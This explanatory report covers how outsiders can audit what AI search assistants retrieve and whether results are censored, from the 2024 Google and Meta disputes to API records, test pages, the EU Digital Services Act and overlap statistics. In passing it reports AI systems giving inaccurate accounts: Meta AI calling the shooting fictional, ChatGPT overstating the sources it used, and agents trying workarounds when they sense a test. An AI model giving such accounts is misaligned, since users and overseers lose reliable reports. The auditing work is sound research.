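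Cercone and Swann (2024), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, repeated the disputed Google searches on 29 and 30 July. Musk had complained that a search for "Donald Trump" showed only news about Kamala Harris. The reporters got a similar box of headlines on a phone, labelled "News about Harris - Donald Trump". The videos on X didn't show what was below the box. When the reporters scrolled down, they found that the other results were mostly about Trump. A search for Harris also brought up stories about both candidates.

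The other complaints concerned autocomplete, the list of suggestions that Google shows while someone is typing. Google can still return results for a search that autocomplete doesn't suggest. Fortune (2024) typed "assassination attempt on Trump" in a private browser window and got no suggestions, but pressing enter brought up several recent articles about the shooting.

Google acknowledged problems with autocomplete. It said the feature offered nothing about the shooting because its protections against suggestions about political violence were out of date. It attributed the strange suggestions for "President Donald", which included Donald Duck, to a separate bug that affected politicians of both parties. For instance, "President Ba" led to "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama. Google began releasing fixes on 29 July.

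The reporters' tests also show that a single screenshot can be unreliable. Musk's screenshot showed Donald Duck and Donald Regan as suggestions, while PolitiFact saw Donald Trump first when it tested the Google app. Fortune got no suggestions for the same words. Google was changing the feature that week, and suggestions can depend on a person's search history and whether they are signed in.

Google had deliberately restricted search suggestions about political violence, though it says it never meant to hide the shooting. The evidence doesn't support the claim that Google banned searches for Trump or removed news of the shooting from its results.

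The complaint about Meta was partly right. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said the company had "programmed" its assistant "to simply not answer questions" about the shooting. He said early reports of breaking news are often contradictory, and Meta preferred a generic reply to a wrong one. Users who received the generic reply had no way of knowing that Meta had deliberately blocked an answer. One was told that the assistant didn't always have up-to-date information.

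Kaplan gave a different explanation, hallucination, for the small number of answers that called the shooting fictional. In one exchange, a user asked why Meta AI had plenty of information about Harris's campaign and none about the attack, and it replied that the campaign was real and the attack was not. The assistant may have had no good information about its own restriction and made up a reason for it, so the two explanations are compatible. Meta had updated the assistant by the end of July, when three PolitiFact employees tried the same questions and all got a summary of the shooting.

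Experts told PolitiFact that they didn't believe either company was intentionally favouring a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that doing so could damage their businesses. His argument is a reason to doubt the accusation, but it is weaker evidence than the searches, since companies sometimes take foolish risks.

### Missing AI summaries about Trump and dementia

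In autumn 2025, a similar dispute arose over Google's AI Overviews. The technology website The Verge searched for "does trump show signs of dementia" and got a message that no AI Overview was available. Lubin, in *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*, reports that The Independent repeated the search and did not get the message, but did get it for "is trump in cognitive decline". The same question about Joe Biden produced a summary.

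Google still showed the ordinary results. The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* notes that The Verge's search returned a list of websites alongside the message. In AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, The Independent's question about Trump returned ten links to news reports, while its question about Biden returned a written summary. A headline about Google "blocking searches" could easily mislead readers, because the summary was missing but users could still find articles about Trump's mental health through either search.

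According to Blavity, The Verge's dementia question about Biden didn't produce an AI Overview in ordinary search either, though in that case no message about one appeared. The difference was clearest in AI Mode, where both news organisations got links for Trump and a summary for Biden.

Google told The Independent that its systems automatically decide when an AI response will be useful, and that the outcome is "not always 100 percent consistent". It added that AI Mode may show only links for some topics, such as current events. The reply explains why The Independent couldn't reproduce the original message, but Google didn't say whether anyone there had written a rule about Trump's health.

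*Google appears to be throttling AI searches about Trump’s obviously addled mental state* (Kennedy, 2025) quotes The Verge suggesting two possible motives for such a rule. Google might have worried about giving inaccurate information on a sensitive subject, or about how the president would respond. That week, Google had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube. The timing makes the second motive plausible, but nobody produced an instruction, an internal document or an admission like those from xAI and Meta.

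Only Trump was in office, so questions about his health were also more likely to count as current events, which could explain the difference without favouritism. Repeating the question with the names of other elderly leaders in office would help to test this. If Google wrote summaries about all of them but withheld Trump's, its general explanation would look much weaker.

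## How can an outsider see what the model received?

The Verge and The Independent could see what Google displayed for their questions about Trump, but not what Google's model had received. No outsider can see everything that reaches the model in a commercial assistant. Five methods, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, reveal parts of it. Anyone can save the sources displayed in a chat, but the other methods take some technical skill.

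### The sources displayed in the chat

1. Ask the question in a new conversation and save the whole answer.
2. Open the list of sources and copy every address, in order.
3. Take a screenshot that includes the date, the time and the name of the model, if the interface gives one.
4. Save the disputed page to the Wayback Machine, so that there is a dated copy if the publisher changes it.

The interface may not name the model. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT without logging in for *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of shopping advice from chatbots, and found no model name on the page. When they asked, ChatGPT gave the name gpt-5.6-luna, which they couldn't verify.

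They also found that assistants attach sources differently. Gemini links a source to the text it supports, so a user can check one sentence against one page. ChatGPT's interface gives sources for the answer as a whole, which makes it harder to tell where a doubtful sentence came from.

The assistant probably found any page that appears in the list, but the list doesn't show how much of the page's text the model read or why other pages are missing.

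### The record that comes with an API answer

A programmer who sends the question through an API gets a structured record along with the answer. The record covers only that request, and the chatbot may search differently. The main APIs also differ in how much they include in the record.

| API | Queries | Pages | Text the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, search tool | Yes | Address, title and date of last update for each result | Encrypted, except for short quotations in citations |
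| Anthropic, fetch tool | Not applicable | Address and title of the fetched page | Readable |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Usually | All pages consulted, on request, and the pages cited | Not included, according to the documentation |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions API | No | Cited pages only | Not included |
| Google, Gemini API | Yes | Pages that support the answer | Not included |

Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI promises answers with inline citations, which are the narrowest of these source layers.

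#### Anthropic

Anthropic puts the encrypted text of each search result in a field called `encrypted_content`, which the programmer has to send back unchanged to continue the conversation. The API then decrypts it and restores the results to Claude's context window. If the field is missing or altered, the request fails, so the programmer can't edit the text between messages.

This lets a tester question the model repeatedly about one set of results. The tester saves the response, sends it back with a request such as "Copy the text you received from the third result, without searching again", and repeats this several times from the same saved point. If the copies differ, at least some contain errors. Copies that match word for word are probably real text, but they aren't proof, because the model may be reproducing a famous page from its training data. The search count in each new response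 should be zero, and dynamic filtering should be off for the original search.

The number of input tokens gives a rough idea of how much text the tester can't see. In Anthropic's Claude Shannon example, the question is a few words long but the count is 6,039, which includes search results and the tool's own instructions. If the same search normally uses 6,000 tokens and one run uses 900, the model probably received much less text that time.

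Anthropic's fetch tool is far more open. It returns the text of a web page in a readable field called `data`, and a PDF as an encoded file that the programmer can decode. It therefore makes sense for a tester to fetch a suspicious address from the search results, save the text, and compare it with the live page using a program that marks every difference. The fetch may use a different copy of the page from the search, so a complete fetched page doesn't prove that the search extract was complete.

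The fetch tool's error codes can also distinguish a filtered page from a broken one. The code `url_not_accessible` means the tool tried to get the page and failed. `url_not_allowed` means domain rules or restrictions on the model blocked the address, but it doesn't show who set them. Both errors arrive inside a response with the success code 200, so a program that logs only the 200 will count a blocked page as a success.

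#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Responses API labels each step of a search. `search` means the model searched the web, `open_page` means it opened a page, and `find_in_page` means it looked for something within a page. Only reasoning models can open pages or look for things within them. If a newspaper article appears among the sources but the record has no `open_page` step for it, the model may have seen only an extract.

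To get the full list of sources, the programmer has to add this line to the request:

```
include: ["web_search_call.action.sources"]
```

If a page appears in this list but not among the citations, the search found it but the answer didn't cite it. This doesn't prove that the model read the page, because OpenAI describes the list both as the addresses "retrieved" and as those the model "consulted", and these may not be the same.

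OpenAI's documentation describes a raw-results field only for image searches. Programmers have asked for the text of web results too. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Return Web Search results as plaintext*, one member explains that the tool opens and reads pages in several rounds that the programmer never sees. The member suspects that OpenAI limits the output to avoid objections from publishers. That guess would explain the missing text without any censorship.

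*Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* reports an independent test that rhyannonjoy ran for the Agent Ecosystem Testing project, sending the same set of questions to an older model, GPT-4o, several times. OpenAI's record contained a search call every time for questions about live data and recent events, and never for those about a fixed fact or simple arithmetic. The record listed 12 sources whether the programmer asked for a low or a high amount of search text, so the number of sources doesn't show how much the model read.

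The same project compared the record with the model's own account. In *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, rhyannonjoy reports that the model often overstated how many sources it had used. A tester should therefore count the entries in the record instead of asking the model.

Some older applications use the Chat Completions API, which provides much weaker evidence. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that it returned neither a list of sources nor a record of the search. The number of citations also varied a lot, with one question about live data producing four in the first run and none in the next two.

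#### Google

Google's API returns Gemini's search queries, a list of web sources, and the links between those sources and passages in the answer. In Google's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. Gemini searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024", and the API lists Al Jazeera and UEFA as sources. Each source's title is only the name of the website, and its address is a Google redirect, so a tester has to follow the redirect to find out which page it was.

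According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, this record from the Gemini API contains only the sources used in the answer, not the complete set retrieved, although Google Cloud's reference guide describes it as containing "the retrieved sources". A tester can therefore not use it to tell a page that the model found but didn't use from one that the search never found, whereas OpenAI's API sometimes lets a tester show that the model found a page and didn't cite it.

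### Network traffic from the chatbot's own web page

A chatbot's server can send the browser more data than the page displays. Ablove and colleagues used this traffic to catch Qwen hiding a finished answer, and Resoneo used it to find the tags on ChatGPT's search results. Modern browsers have a built-in recorder, so a user doesn't need special software. In Chrome or Firefox on a computer:

1. Open a new conversation, press F12 and choose the Network tab. Turn on the option that keeps the log when the page changes.
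2. Ask the question and wait for the answer to finish.
3. Save the log as a HAR file, a text file that lists the browser's requests and the server's responses.
4. Search the file for a distinctive phrase from the answer on the screen.
5. Search the file for the address of the missing page.

Searching the file for a phrase from the answer shows whether the recording captured the answer in readable form. Browsers don't always save text that arrives in small pieces, as chatbot answers do, and the server may encode it. If the file doesn't contain an answer that is visible on screen, the absence of a web address from the file isn't evidence of anything. The file may also contain login details that would let someone else into the account, so the user should remove them before sharing it, or record a session without logging in.

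Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did this on a larger scale in their audit. They sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites three times each, with a fresh browser profile each time. They saved the page as displayed, a screenshot and the network traffic. The traffic showed search activity, the full addresses of Gemini's citations and data behind ChatGPT's product displays.

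They also recorded zero when they could read a list of sources and it was empty, but marked the list as missing when they couldn't find or read it. Otherwise, a failure of the recording software could easily look like an assistant with no sources.

If the missing page's address turns up in the traffic but not on the screen, the server sent it and the interface left it out. That can be strong evidence about the interface. But the browser receives only what the AI company's servers send it. The search provider sends its results to those servers, where the text enters the model's context window, so a page that is absent from the traffic could still have reached the model.

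The company can also stop sending useful data at any time. The tags that Resoneo studied are gone, so nobody can repeat that test in the same way.

### A search tool that the tester runs

A programmer can get a complete record of what the model receives by replacing the provider's search tool with a custom one, which the APIs let them describe to the model. When the model calls this tool, the programmer's own software runs the search and returns the results, so it can log everything it sends.

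1. Describe a tool that takes a search query, and leave the provider's built-in search out of the request. Google lets Gemini 3 models use built-in and custom tools together, so a built-in search left on by mistake could bring in pages that the tester never logs.
2. When the model sends a query, save it, pass it to a search company's API and save the complete response.
3. Save the exact text that the software sends to the model.
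4. Save the model's answer.

A tester can compare the search company's response with the text sent to the model to see whether the tester's own software lost anything, then compare that text with the answer to see what the model left out or changed. The tester can also send the same saved results repeatedly, which removes any differences caused by a new search.

This setup can directly test a model's claims of censorship. Suppose a tester gives a model ten unaltered pages in each of 20 new conversations and asks whether anyone has edited them. The model wrongly answers yes six times. The tester then deletes a paragraph from one page and repeats the test. If the model now answers yes seven times out of 20, its claims are almost useless as evidence. If it answers yes 19 times and identifies the right page, its claims are worth taking seriously, at least for edits of that kind.

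However, these findings show only how the model handles search results, not what the provider's built-in tool sends it. A tester could build a tool on Brave Search, which Claude appears to use, and find that every page reaches Claude intact. That would show only that Claude can use those pages when it gets them, and Anthropic could still be filtering results in its own tool.

The log also has to contain the pages themselves. The member of OpenAI's forum suggested building a tool that asks a second AI model to search and pass on what it finds. That would be convenient, but the second model could leave things out or make them up, and the log would then contain its altered version instead of the original pages.

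### A marked test page

A marked test page is a page the tester controls that has a unique string in its text and a log of its visitors. It is the strongest of these methods for checking a provider's own fetch tool, because the tester knows exactly what the page contained and can see whether anything visited it.

#### Preparing the page

The page can be short and dull, such as some notes about herons. Put one made-up reference code near the top, another in the middle and a third at the end, for example:

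```
copper-lantern-5821
violet-anchor-3307
marble-thistle-9146
```

The codes should appear only in the page's text. If a code is also in the page's address or the user's question, the model can repeat it without opening the page. For the same reason, the codes should be impossible to guess.

Unique codes placed in a web page can show which parts of it a tool reads. *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation*, by the security company Arcjet, describes putting such codes in the HTML (text and structure), CSS (visual styling) and JavaScript of small test pages, then asking assistants about them. If a model returns the codes in the HTML but not the one that JavaScript adds, the tool probably doesn't run scripts.

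#### Running the test

1. **Publish the page** at a new address that no other page links to. Keep the address short, because Anthropic's fetch tool rejects any over 250 characters.
2. **Check the log.** Open the page in a private browser window and make sure that the visit appears. If it doesn't, the log can't be trusted for the rest of the test.
3. **Ask for the page by its address.** Turn off the assistant's memory, start a new conversation, paste the full address and ask what the page is about. Claude's fetch tool can only open addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so describing the page isn't enough.
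4. **Read the server log.** Look for a visit at that time and note the visitor's declared name and the status code.
5. **Ask for the codes verbatim.** Compare them with the originals character by character, and check the log again, because the question may have triggered another visit.
6. **Change all three codes and repeat** the test at the same address, in a new conversation.
7. **Start again at a new address.** This shows whether the result depends on a stored copy of the old one.

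A log entry might look like this made-up example, which leaves out part of the visitor's name:

```
203.0.113.7 [05/Oct/2026:14:02:11] "GET /heron-notes" 200 1834 "ChatGPT-User"
```

The web server's log records each visitor's IP address, the time, the page requested, the status code, the number of bytes sent and the name the visitor's software gives. That name may be an ordinary browser's, so the time and the page's unpublished URL are often better clues. Using a different URL for each assistant makes it easier to match visits to requests.

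It is best not to tell the model that this is a test. According to the design notes for the Agent Reading Test, which checks how well AI agents read web pages, an agent may try "heroic workarounds" if it thinks someone is measuring its abilities (quoted on the link blog skybrian). An agent that tries three other ways of opening a page after the normal one fails would give a misleading picture of what users get.

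The model also plays no part in scoring the Agent Reading Test. It reads pages and answers questions, then a form compares its answers with known codes for 16 of the 20 points, and a person judges the other four. A tester with one page can likewise avoid asking the model whether it received everything.

#### Reading the result

| Server log | Model's copy of the codes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
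| No visit | Wrong | The tool didn't get the page, and the model made up the codes |
| No visit | Old codes | The tool used a stored copy |
| Visit | Correct | The tool and the model both handled this page properly |
| Visit | Some or all missing | The server responded, but text was lost before or during the answer |

**No visit and wrong text.** A server log could have confirmed or ruled out this outcome in the Gemini browsing case. The model may have received an error or nothing at all. The tester should check whether a hosting service such as Cloudflare sits in front of the server, because it can block an AI visitor's request before it reaches the server's own log. The service may log blocked requests separately.

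The tool can read a stored copy without visiting the page, so a missing log entry doesn't mean that the tool failed. On the first attempt at a new address, it shouldn't have a copy yet. If the codes are correct but no visit was logged, the hosting service may have answered from its own stored copy, and the service's own log should show the request. In later attempts, old codes are good evidence that the AI company's tool stored the page. Memory has to be off because codes remembered from an earlier conversation would look much the same.

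If the page was visited and the model returns the correct text, nobody removed or changed the codes on it during that attempt. To check the rest of the text, the tester can also ask for whole paragraphs.

**A visit and missing text.** The status code shows whether the server sent the page. A 403 means that it refused the request, so the tool never got the page. If the server did send it, which codes are missing suggests where the text was lost. If the code at the top of the page arrives but the one at the bottom doesn't, the tool probably cut the page short. If only the middle code is missing, extraction or a filter may have removed that part, or the model may have skipped it. With Anthropic's fetch tool, the tester can check by looking for the missing code in the readable `data` field. If it is there, the tool returned it and the loss happened later, in a filter or in the answer.

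A wrong character or two in an otherwise correct code is more likely a copying error than an edit. The tester should repeat the request several times before treating any result as typical.

#### Testing a sensitive subject

A page about herons can't reveal a filter that targets political criticism, so the tester can publish two pages of the same layout and length, with the codes in the same places. One contains neutral text, and the other contains the kind of passage the user believes someone is removing.

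Suppose the codes come back from the neutral page in all ten attempts but from the political page in only one, and the log shows a normal visit every time. The difference could come from a filter on the tool, a filter on the answer or the model's refusal to repeat the political content. Asking only for the codes makes a refusal less likely. If the readable tool result contains the whole political page in all ten attempts, the fetch tool is not the cause.

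A marked test page mainly tests fetching, because a search can return the page only after the search provider has indexed it, which may take weeks or never happen. Seiden and colleagues waited two months before they questioned chatbots about their websites. Even a perfect result on a tester's page can't show how a tool treats a particular newspaper, since a domain filter could block only that newspaper.

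### What only the provider can show

Suppose a search finds ten pages and a filter removes one before the tool returns its results. The API record and the browser's traffic would both list the same nine pages, and the tester's own page would work normally, so no method described above would reveal the filter. The company's internal log might show all ten pages and the rule that removed one. The company's filter list would show whether the rule applied to a website, a subject or a type of spam.

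Users can't normally get these records. xAI and Meta confirmed what they had done only after public complaints. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) will soon give regulators and some researchers a stronger position with OpenAI.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, added ChatGPT to the Digital Services Act's list of very large online search engines on 31 August 2026. The list covers search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web, and calls it a "hybrid service". ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the act, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*.

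The Commission's text gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to start meeting the extra duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, which fits that deadline, but MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November. ChatGPT already had to follow the act's general rules for search engines.

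The designation gives different rights to different people:

- **The Commission** gains powers to investigate how ChatGPT and related systems work. It supervises OpenAI together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because the service is established in Ireland.
- **Vetted researchers** can request data under Article 40(4) of the act. The research has to help detect or understand systemic risks, or assess how well OpenAI is reducing them.
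- **Other researchers**, including those at nonprofits, have a right under Article 40(12) to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

Neither of these articles gives an ordinary user who suspects censorship access to OpenAI's logs. Article 40(12) covers what is already public, so it won't help much with hidden tool results. Article 40(4) is more promising. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the act names media pluralism as an area of systemic risk. They argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should therefore cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

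On that reading, a vetted researcher could ask for a sample of ChatGPT's logged search results on an election and the list of websites its search excludes. Comparing the two would show whether excluded news sites had been likely to appear. But the right to request these records doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will hand them over, and researchers can't test that right until the duties apply. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors from news sites.

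It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the duties will apply to the search function, but that it remains open whether the chat function counts as a related system. This could matter to someone investigating a missing page, because if the search tool returned the page and the model left it out, OpenAI might argue that the cause lies in the chat function.

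Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Google's assistants as the only ones with this designation, so a researcher studying Claude or Perplexity can't use these data rights and still depends on the company's cooperation.

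## How are the model's results compared fairly with the user's?

Most people will never see a company's logs, so they have to compare the results they can record from the model and from their own searches. The two lists will almost always differ, so a fair comparison has to show whether they differ more than the results of two ordinary searches would.

Researchers had a similar problem twenty years ago, when some academics suspected that the search APIs that Google, MSN and Yahoo offered programmers used older and smaller indexes than the public websites. McCown and Nelson tested this in *Search Engines and Their Public Interfaces* (2007) by sending the same queries to each company's API and website every day for about five months in 2006. They compared the top 100 results for 50 popular search terms and 50 computer science terms.

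Google's API and website never gave the same 100 results in the same order, and they gave the same top ten only 4% of the time. The top tens matched 38% of the time for MSN and 32% for Yahoo. But each company's results also changed from day to day. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, both the API and the website averaged about 0.94 or 0.95 against their own results from the day before.

McCown and Nelson also tested whether the APIs used older indexes than the websites. If an API's index had been a few days behind, its results should have most resembled the website's results from a few days earlier. They most resembled the website's results from the same day, so the API indexes were probably not older. Google's and Yahoo's API indexes may have been smaller, because their websites often reported more matches than the APIs for the same query. Anyone who suspects a search tool of using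 an old index could run the same test by saving the public results every day for a week or two.

### Matching the two searches

Two identical searches can give different results, so a fair comparison requires measuring that ordinary variation. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured it with duplicate accounts in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers ran 80 searches automatically. For every search, two accounts with almost no history sent the same query at the same time. The researchers had set up both accounts identically, so any difference between their results was noise.

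On Google, users' results were 11.7% more likely to differ from a control account's than two control accounts' results were to differ from each other. On Bing, the figure was 15.8%. Only this extra difference counted as personalization. The experiments date from 2012 and 2013, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's search engines, but the method still works.

The noise had several causes. Search engines constantly update their indexes, test changes on some users, and can hold slightly different versions of an index in different data centres. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

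Hannák and colleagues also created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as age, browser or search history. Only two features made a measurable difference, which were whether the user was logged in and the location of their IP address. *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019) reviews other audits that found location important, including one in which its effect varied with the type of query.

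To compare a search tool with a public search engine, a tester can adapt these methods as follows:

1. Copy the model's exact query from the API record or the search activity on the screen, and type it into the search engine.
2. Use the same index where possible. That probably means Brave Search for Claude and, as a rough match, Google for Gemini. ChatGPT's mix of sources has no public equivalent.
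3. Compare the search engine's results page with the pages the tool returned, not just the few that the model cited.
4. Run both searches within seconds of each other.
5. Match the language, country and city. If the API has a location setting, set it to the place where the browser appears to be.
6. Use a fresh, logged-out browser for the public search. For the model, start a new conversation with memory turned off.
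7. Run every search at least three times on each side, and shuffle the order of the queries each time.
8. Include control queries, which resemble the sensitive ones but concern something nobody has a reason to hide.
9. Save the pages and screenshots, using the methods described earlier, and note the time and settings of each search.

Comparing an assistant's website with its API requires most of the same precautions. The main difference is that the tester gives both the same question, and each then generates its own search queries. If the sources differ, the queries may be the reason.

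### Measuring how much two lists share

Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. It runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they contain the same items.

Suppose a search tool and a public search engine each return ten pages, and four pages are on both lists. The lists contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different pages, so the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. Suppose the tester then repeats the tool's search, and its two lists share seven pages, an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54. The tester should compare 0.25 with 0.54 rather than with 1, because even the tool's own lists don't match completely.

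The difference between the tool and the search engine still seems real, though one repeat isn't enough to be sure. A single missing page means little, since three of the tool's ten pages disappeared when only the time had changed.

Before counting matches, the tester has to decide when to treat two addresses as the same page. A redirect or a tracking code can give one page two addresses, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues followed redirects and removed tracking codes before comparing lists. Counting both exact pages and domains (whole websites) also helps. If the tool returns one BBC article and the search engine returns another, the lists share a domain but not a page.

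Jaccard overlap is harder to interpret when one list is much longer than the other. If a chatbot displays three sources and all three are among the ten on a results page, the Jaccard overlap is 3/10, or 0.30. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, which gives 3/3, or 1. Reporting both numbers shows whether the lists disagree or one is just shorter.

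Neither measure takes account of order. If a newspaper falls from first place to tenth, both stay the same, although far fewer people will see the article. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists like these, which may be incomplete and share only some of their items. It gives more weight to agreement near the top:

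```
RBO = (1 − p) × (A1 + p·A2 + p²·A3 + p³·A4 + ...)
```

A1 is 1 if both lists have the same first item and 0 if they don't. A2 is the share of the first two items that the lists have in common, A3 is the share of the first three, and so on. The tester chooses p, a number between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top of the lists.

Take the two lists of ten that share four pages, and set p to 0.9. If the four shared pages are in the first four places on both lists, in the same order, RBO is about 0.66. If they are in the last four places, again in the same order, it is about 0.19. Jaccard overlap is 0.25 either way. (Both RBO figures assume that the lists would continue to agree at the same rate after the tenth result.)

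RBO makes sense for ranked search results. It is less useful for the sources a chatbot displays, because their order may reflect only where the answer cites them.

### The September 2026 audit

The shopping audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues is a good example of such a comparison. The researchers took 117 questions from public collections of real chatbot conversations and kept the original spelling. They sent each question three times under five conditions: ChatGPT's website, ChatGPT's API, Gemini's website, Gemini's API, and Google Search, where they looked for an AI Overview.

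Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced a response. Almost all the others were Google searches for which the researchers could not recover an AI Overview.

For ChatGPT and Gemini, the researchers paired each website request with an API request. Their software sent the same question to the API as soon as it had captured the website's answer, with a median delay of 0.17 seconds. The website requests came from home internet addresses in the Netherlands, and the researchers set the location for OpenAI's API to Amsterdam. Gemini's API has no such setting, so Google could infer the location only from the request's internet address.

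They then calculated the average Jaccard overlap of the sources displayed:

| Comparison | ChatGPT, domains | ChatGPT, pages | Gemini, domains | Gemini, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and API | 12.0% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Repeats on the website | 26.0% | 18.1% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Repeats through the API | 37.9% | 13.3% | 43.0% | 34.1% |

For both companies, the website and API results had less in common with each other than either had with its own repeats. Changes over time can't explain this, because the repeats were typically about two hours apart, while the website and API requests were only moments apart, which should have made their results more alike.

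When the same request was made twice on ChatGPT's website, the two answers shared about a quarter of their domains on average. The average number of different domains per question rose from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three. A newspaper missing from one answer may well appear when the user asks again.

ChatGPT's website and API shared no domains in 60.9% of pairs, and Gemini's shared none in 43.4%, so someone who compared the two once for ChatGPT would probably find nothing in common. Short lists are part of the reason. When ChatGPT's website displayed any sources, it typically displayed three domains, and two lists of three that share one domain have an overlap of only 1/5, or 20%.

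These questions were about what to buy. A company has little reason to censor advice about phones, though it might have commercial reasons to favour some sources. Low overlap on a political question is weak evidence of censorship because shopping questions produce it too.

ChatGPT's API displayed manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its website did, and technology magazines such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide less often. A tester who used only the API could have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT steers its ordinary users away from independent reviews. Gemini's API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube.

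The audit also found that ChatGPT's API search returned an average of 37.38 pages per request and the answer cited 3.22, all of them among the pages returned. If a user compares ten Google results with ChatGPT's three cited sources and finds that eight of the ten aren't cited, some or all of those eight could be among the about 34 pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

The researchers couldn't tell why the websites and APIs differed, so they don't claim that using an API instead of a website causes the difference by itself. They chose API models that seemed closest to those on the websites, but ChatGPT's website didn't reliably identify its model, and the companies may use different settings or hidden instructions for their websites and APIs. The researchers tested only general shopping questions, mostly in English and from one country, and didn't include Claude.

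### Other comparisons of websites, apps and APIs

A separate study of ChatGPT, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), found even less overlap. The researchers sent each of 401 multiple-choice questions from two tests of bias and safety to ChatGPT's website and its API, three times with search on and three times with it off, which produced 4,812 responses. With search on, the website and the API shared only 4% of their cited pages and 7% of their domains, even after the researchers combined the sources from all three attempts.

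The comparison included only the sources cited in the text of an answer, so adding the extra links in ChatGPT's Sources panel would have changed it.

The answers differed much less than the sources. On the bias test with search on, two attempts produced different answers 14.3% of the time on the website and 12.8% of the time through the API. Answers differed between the website and the API 16.3% of the time. A user may therefore be wrong to assume that an answer would have changed if the model had cited another page.

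Refusals were rare and inconsistent. The researchers recorded six, all on the bias test with search off, and ChatGPT refused most of the questions involved in only one of three attempts. A user who got that one refusal might think ChatGPT had banned the subject.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot websites and APIs give different answers even without search. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions between March and May 2026. Their software waited until every session was ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds. They turned off search for ChatGPT and Claude, but couldn't for Gemini, so they told it not to search.

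The APIs were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the websites. The researchers tried to make the APIs behave like the websites by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the settings available to programmers. This sometimes changed the results but didn't reliably close the gap. A tester who finds that the website and the API answer a political question differently can't assume that search caused the difference.

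Even an assistant's website and phone app can show different sources. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at a Beijing company, compared the two for Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. It used 614 questions, mainly about brands and services, and repeated each one three times.

| Assistant | Jaccard overlap, pages | Jaccard overlap, domains | Overlap coefficient, domains |
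|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Doubao | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Tencent Yuanbao | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Qwen | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Doubao's overlap coefficient of 0.79 means most of the domains on the shorter list were also on the longer one. Qwen's website cited about 20 sources per answer and its app about 11, but this difference in length doesn't explain the low overlap. When the researchers cut Qwen's lists to the same length, the Jaccard overlap of domains was still 0.19.

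Zhen and colleagues combined the three repeats before comparing the website with the app. This reduces the effect of chance on the comparison, but it doesn't measure how much the website or the app varies from one repeat to the next. Their figures are therefore harder to interpret than those from the shopping audit, which reported the repeats separately.

Companies can also change an assistant during a study without announcing it. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's website gave ratings from 10 to 92. In the second week of November, it consistently gave 70 to 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The API's average stayed at about 25. If a tester had recorded the website in October and the API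 in November, the change on the website would have distorted the comparison.

A model's behaviour through an API can change between tests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations with two older ChatGPT models to see whether the models encouraged delusions. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Encarnación and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting all their responses within a week. A tester can also repeat some of the first searches at the end to check for changes.

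Using the AI company's own API is safer than using a service that passes requests on to it. Scarso and colleagues stopped using one such service, OpenRouter, because ratings obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained through the companies' APIs. Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter for all their API conversations, so the service may account for some of the difference they found between ChatGPT's website and API.

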